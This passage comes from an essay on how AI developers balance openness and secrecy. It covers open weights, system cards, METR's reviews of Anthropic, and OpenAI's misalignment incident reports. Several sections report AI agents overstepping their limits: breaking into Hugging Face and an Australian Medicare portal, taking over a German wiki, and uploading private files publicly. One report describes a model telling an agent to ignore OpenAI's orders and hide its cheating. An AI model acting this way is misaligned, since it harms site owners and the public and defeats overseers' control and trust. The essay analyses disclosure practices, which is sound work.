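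Commercial motives can favour openness too. In an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, later disclosed in the lawsuit, Altman said he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He hoped to do so before the start-up Stability AI did, because the release would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A free model from the leader can therefore weaken competitors, whereas Bostrom feared that open code would strengthen them and Musk hoped that openness would.

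Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of breaking a commitment to open-source its language models, while OpenAI denied that any formal founding agreement existed, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Musk's lawyer argued that OpenAI had abandoned open-sourcing and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. The lawyer presented the two goals as going together, although Musk had agreed in 2016 with an email that treated them as conflicting. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict did not decide whether the founders' statements about openness had ever bound the company.

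### Open weights again

In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model that anyone could download, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not the highest priority, *Fortune* (2025) reported. OpenAI had previously said that it did not release open models partly because it feared Chinese firms would use its technology to improve their own, according to another *Fortune* report (2025). That reason became much weaker once a Chinese firm had a strong open model.

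That August OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first such release since GPT-2. Weights are the numerical parameters that others need to run and modify a trained model. OpenAI kept the training data private and continued to sell access to stronger models whose weights it did not release. Releasing a model weaker than the best ones does little to narrow the leading developer's margin, so Bostrom's main objection hardly applies. Misuse is the greater concern, because users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards.

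Before the release, OpenAI tested for this by training the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and computer hacking. It concluded that the model still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk and added little to what other open models could already do. With GPT-2, OpenAI had released one size at a time and watched what people did with it. This time it tried to find the worst use beforehand, which is more demanding because once thousands of people have copied a model, a company can't withdraw it the way it can shut down a service. The test also had to allow for better retraining methods that nobody had invented yet.

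## Disclosing risks while withholding methods

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish test results and accounts of the risks, but they withhold the weights of their best models and most of the methods used to make them. Nobody in the early debate asked for exactly this combination. In September 2026, OpenAI also began publishing regular reports of its models misbehaving. The open models it released in 2025 are exceptions among its products.

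| What can be secret | Smigrodzki's proposal, 2002 | Singularity Institute, 2000–2001 | Leading closed developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and aims | Public | Public | Public |
| Theory | Public | Public | Mostly secret, apart from some safety research |
| Code, and now weights | Public | Secret | Secret |
| Progress | Public | Secret near the end | Public for released models, patchy for internal ones |

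The institute published its theory, and Yudkowsky's plan would have kept the final run secret. The companies do nearly the reverse, advertising their models' performance but withholding their training methods. Nobody could make money from *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, whereas a training method can now save a competitor months of work. Because good test results also attract customers, commercial interest alone would lead companies to do much of this, though it would be unlikely to lead a company to publicise its own models' break-ins.

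### System cards and outside evaluators

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model. It describes how the company tested the model, for example for hacking skill or a tendency to deceive, what the tests found and which safeguards the company added. Some cards also describe misbehaviour by models inside the company. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, compiled a collection called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Of the 24 incidents it drew from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, and 13 of them concerned a single model, Mythos Preview. Ranking companies by this count would penalise the one that disclosed the most. METR also found that many public accounts contained too little information to grade easily.

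Cards are usually vaguer about methods than about risks. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores companies on what they disclose, gave Anthropic a point for explaining how it acquired its training data. The card for Claude 4 had listed only broad categories that would be of little use to a rival: public web pages, data from third parties and contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself.

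The company chooses the tests and writes the card, so some developers let outsiders check their work. METR has carried out trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, though they give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a typical review, the company shows METR confidential material and METR publishes its conclusions, from which the company may remove secrets.

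In October 2025, METR (2025) read the full version of an Anthropic report on whether its models might sabotage the company, and found the redactions justified on balance. But in May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. That report contained no redactions for METR to assess, but it relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR did not judge whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

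### The November assessment of Anthropic

The hardest test of this system so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the first step towards the self-improvement that Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued about. For about 11 weeks, it examined the scores of unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys and internal documents, and interviewed about 15 key employees.

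METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI. It based the estimate partly on a combined benchmark score, which had been growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

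METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

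As with GPT-3, both reasons support the same policy. The safety reason is sound if Anthropic is more careful than the rivals who would catch up. But the published conclusion may also help those rivals, who now know that a company using AI heavily in its research has roughly doubled its pace, and that outsiders with unusual access saw nothing likely to stop further progress within 12 months. In Bostrom's terms, this is an idea hazard. Anthropic evidently thought the public's need to know outweighed that risk.

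The redactions also made some findings harder to check than others. Readers can argue about the benchmark trend, because METR published it, but not about the analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power, because Anthropic removed it. They therefore have to rely on METR's judgement about the bottlenecks, though METR was unsure of it and had said that its view changed several times as it learned more.

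On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared a report Anthropic had published in August with a private version. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold and that the public report understated the acceleration. Nobody could have established this from the public report alone, which is a strong argument for outside evaluators, though METR could see the private version only because Anthropic had invited it to.

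In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, wished it had redacted less, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full report. A subpoena would let legislators read the report without an invitation, and rivals would see the details only if someone leaked them. Each new reader makes a leak more likely, and attackers also target evaluators. METR's *Updates* reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

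### Reporting what the agents did

OpenAI's regular reports followed a summer in which other people kept discovering what its agents had done. Agents are models that use web browsers and other software to carry out tasks by themselves. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that one of them complained that it had refused to answer. OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits there before OpenAI and two independent firms published technical reports in late August.

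OpenAI knew about the wiki but kept quiet until Reuters reported it in September. It then explained that the episode was similar to others it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. An incident record should include similar episodes, unlike a scientific paper, where one clear example of a behaviour is enough. The public wants to know how often such episodes happen, and the owner of each affected wiki needs to be told. Researchers soon traced the agents to at least 12 more websites, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*.

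On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports. Any employee can now flag an incident, and the safety teams decide whether to disclose it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little more investigation within 12, but it set no deadline for complex cases, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. In one of the six reports, an unreleased model wrote instructions telling an agent to ignore OpenAI's orders and hide its cheating. In another, agents meant to work with local files uploaded them to the public internet because they had trouble sharing them.

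By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour. It had warned from the start that its reports did not show how common such behaviour was. To estimate that, an outsider would need to know how many runs OpenAI had searched and how reliably the search found misbehaviour. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposed that developers keep activity logs and details of an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. Investigators could then check a company's account without the company publishing the logs.

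### The Medicare breach

A breach in Australia fell outside these six- and twelve-day targets. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

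OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of agent runs. On 10 September, it emailed the government agency that ran the portal, using an address where the public could report security flaws. Nobody at the agency read the message for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days for the news to reach the prime minister's office.

OpenAI said it spent the weeks after the discovery "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The data turned out to be fairly harmless, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The framework came out six days after the email and apparently did not mention the case. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggested this was because incidents affecting outsiders go on the slow track.

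The email followed a custom from computer security, in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the owner privately, waits for a repair, and then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally allows 90 days for the repair. The delay protects users, because early publication would also inform attackers.

That custom does not excuse OpenAI's delay. Waiting 90 days is defensible for a public report, but a flaw's owner should be told at once. OpenAI's own agent had also used this flaw to read program files and create a test file on the server, so the agency needed to know quickly to close the hole and find out what else the agent had done.

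The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* noted that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot had, like OpenAI, reported incidents months after they happened.

### What the law requires

After the German wiki came to light, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether OpenAI's silence showed that disclosure should be compulsory. California already required some disclosure. Its SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. METR had to negotiate a comparable right to describe Anthropic's redactions.

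SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it probably didn't qualify.

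The European Union's AI Act gives officials more information than the public. Developers must document how they designed and trained a general-purpose model, and show this to the EU's AI Office on request. Officials must keep it confidential, much as Hibbard's inspectors would have done. The public gets a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that do not comply.

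But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far it covers an internal agent that escapes during an evaluation. Legislators in Europe and the United States were thinking mainly of released models and serious physical harm. The agents that caused most of the trouble in 2026 were internal, and much of the damage was hard to measure. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but the public does not see them.

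### Objections from both sides

Advocates of open weights think the companies are withholding the wrong thing. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a general case for this view in *I support it only if it's open source* (2025). He argued that people who fear a new technology will strengthen the powerful should support it only if its developers make it open source, so that anyone can use it, build on it and look for hidden faults. The usual alternative is to leave it with trustworthy gatekeepers, and he doubted that many exist.

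Open weights solve one problem that METR faced, because anybody with enough computing power can test an open model without an invitation, and the developer cannot redact the results. But weights do not show how the developer trained the model or what the developer's internal agents have done. Buterin wanted developers to publish the process as well as the product, but most open-weight companies keep their training data private. Moonshot publishes the weights of leading models but was late to report its incidents.

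Buterin also left superintelligent AI off the list of technologies he would gladly push forward. He suggested that if a technology seems safe only in the hands of gatekeepers, perhaps nobody should build it. He therefore disagrees with the closed companies, but his argument does not support publishing a superintelligence either.

In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued more confidently that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and that large institutions could use their greater computing power to restrain small groups that misused the models. Hibbard had relied on the same advantage in computing power. A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

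Some supporters of open source share that worry. In 2025 a LessWrong post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027"…*, complained that well-known forecasts hardly mentioned open models, although open models were then only about a year behind the best closed ones. It asked how a model could be terrifying in a careful lab in 2028 but not worth mentioning in 2029, when anyone might run an equally capable one without safeguards.

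Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 forecast, replied that by then far stronger AIs would be helping governments find terrorists and limit the damage. He said a year's delay is so long during an intelligence explosion that "it means irrelevance". His argument holds only if takeoff is fast and the leading AIs are obedient and controlled by people who want to protect everyone. If progress is slower, a dangerous capability could spread before anyone has a defence. A commenter added that researchers had recently spent about $4,500 teaching a small open model to reason about mathematics, so controls on expensive training runs might miss some important advances.

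Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022, sorted its research into secret, private and public, and shared secret work only with particular people. Its head, Connor Leahy, had helped to lead EleutherAI, a volunteer group that released open language models, but he denied that he had changed his mind about openness. He said EleutherAI had never wanted to release everything, had avoided releasing models that would advance the frontier, and had kept some discoveries to itself because they seemed dangerous.

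Conjecture's standard might rule out publishing even METR's conclusion about Anthropic, since other developers can learn from it where to look for faster progress. But if nobody published such conclusions, governments would have to judge the speed of AI progress from released models, which lag behind internal ones. A small company that is not about to release a frontier model can justify strict secrecy more easily than a company whose agents can reach other people's computers.

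### Where the norms came from

Many people in AI safety have a connection with LessWrong or its neighbours. In a 2024 article for the journal *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that members of the AI safety community sustain a common outlook through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and carry it into companies and policy organisations. This explains how an idea could travel from a singularity mailing list to a company. Tracing a particular practice back to the lists also requires a document or person that connects them, and a check on whether another field had the practice first.

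System cards grew out of research on fairness. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents that would show, among other things, whether a model worked equally well for different groups of people. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later attacked the ideology of AI developers, tracing it back through the singularity advocates and Extropians to eugenics. AI companies kept the idea of a standard report and added tests for the dangers that singularity advocates feared.

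Outside evaluation has a clearer link to the singularity community. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded. He was the young theorist Muehlhauser had wanted to consult about the institute's strategy. METR's early tests addressed the fear of an AI acting beyond its makers' control, which had been a subject on SL4. But the practice of having an outsider inspect confidential records and publish an opinion is much older and is familiar from financial auditing. METR has been careful to say that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit.

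Delayed disclosure comes from computer security, where people had argued about it long before LessWrong existed. Locksmiths had a similar dispute in the 1850s, after an American, Alfred Hobbs, picked England's most famous locks at the Great Exhibition. One well-documented route into AI was through *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by researchers from OpenAI, Bostrom's institute and elsewhere, which recommended learning from computer security how to handle dangerous findings. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 a year later, it mentioned the debates about responsible publication in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Bostrom's colleagues therefore helped bring the practice into AI.

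The closest precedent for disclosing a danger while withholding the method comes from biology. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Officials hoped to give the full papers to selected scientists but could not find a practical way. In March 2012, after reading revised versions, the board supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

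Under METR's agreement with Anthropic, selected outsiders can read the full version. The biologists had no such arrangement. The resemblance to the H5N1 plan does not prove that anybody copied it, and Bostrom had published *Information Hazards* before the board met.

The more immediate cause of OpenAI's incident reports was the exposure of the German wiki by journalists and researchers. OpenAI then announced that it was working on a framework and wrote that it was "past time" to define standards, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. Mowshowitz had called an earlier OpenAI account of an internal model's misbehaviour a "Total LessWrong Victory" because events were going as LessWrong had predicted, but the people who predicted such behaviour did not necessarily create the rule for reporting it.

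If AI companies took a norm from the singularity community, it was most likely the rule against publishing methods that would speed up other developers. Soares defended MIRI's secrecy on these grounds in 2018, and Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to accelerate progress. Dario Amodei had also discussed MIRI's work with its leaders years before he co-founded Anthropic. Still, Szilard had made a similar argument about nuclear physics in 1939, and any company has a commercial reason to keep its methods from competitors.

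The two motives can be told apart only when they conflict. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic had a working version of Claude but didn't release it, and later said it had not wanted to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and gained the largest share of the market. Commercial interest is a poor explanation for Anthropic's decision to wait, because waiting hurt its business. The redactions of 2026 hurt its business much less, and they protected its lead over competitors two weeks before it sold shares to the public.
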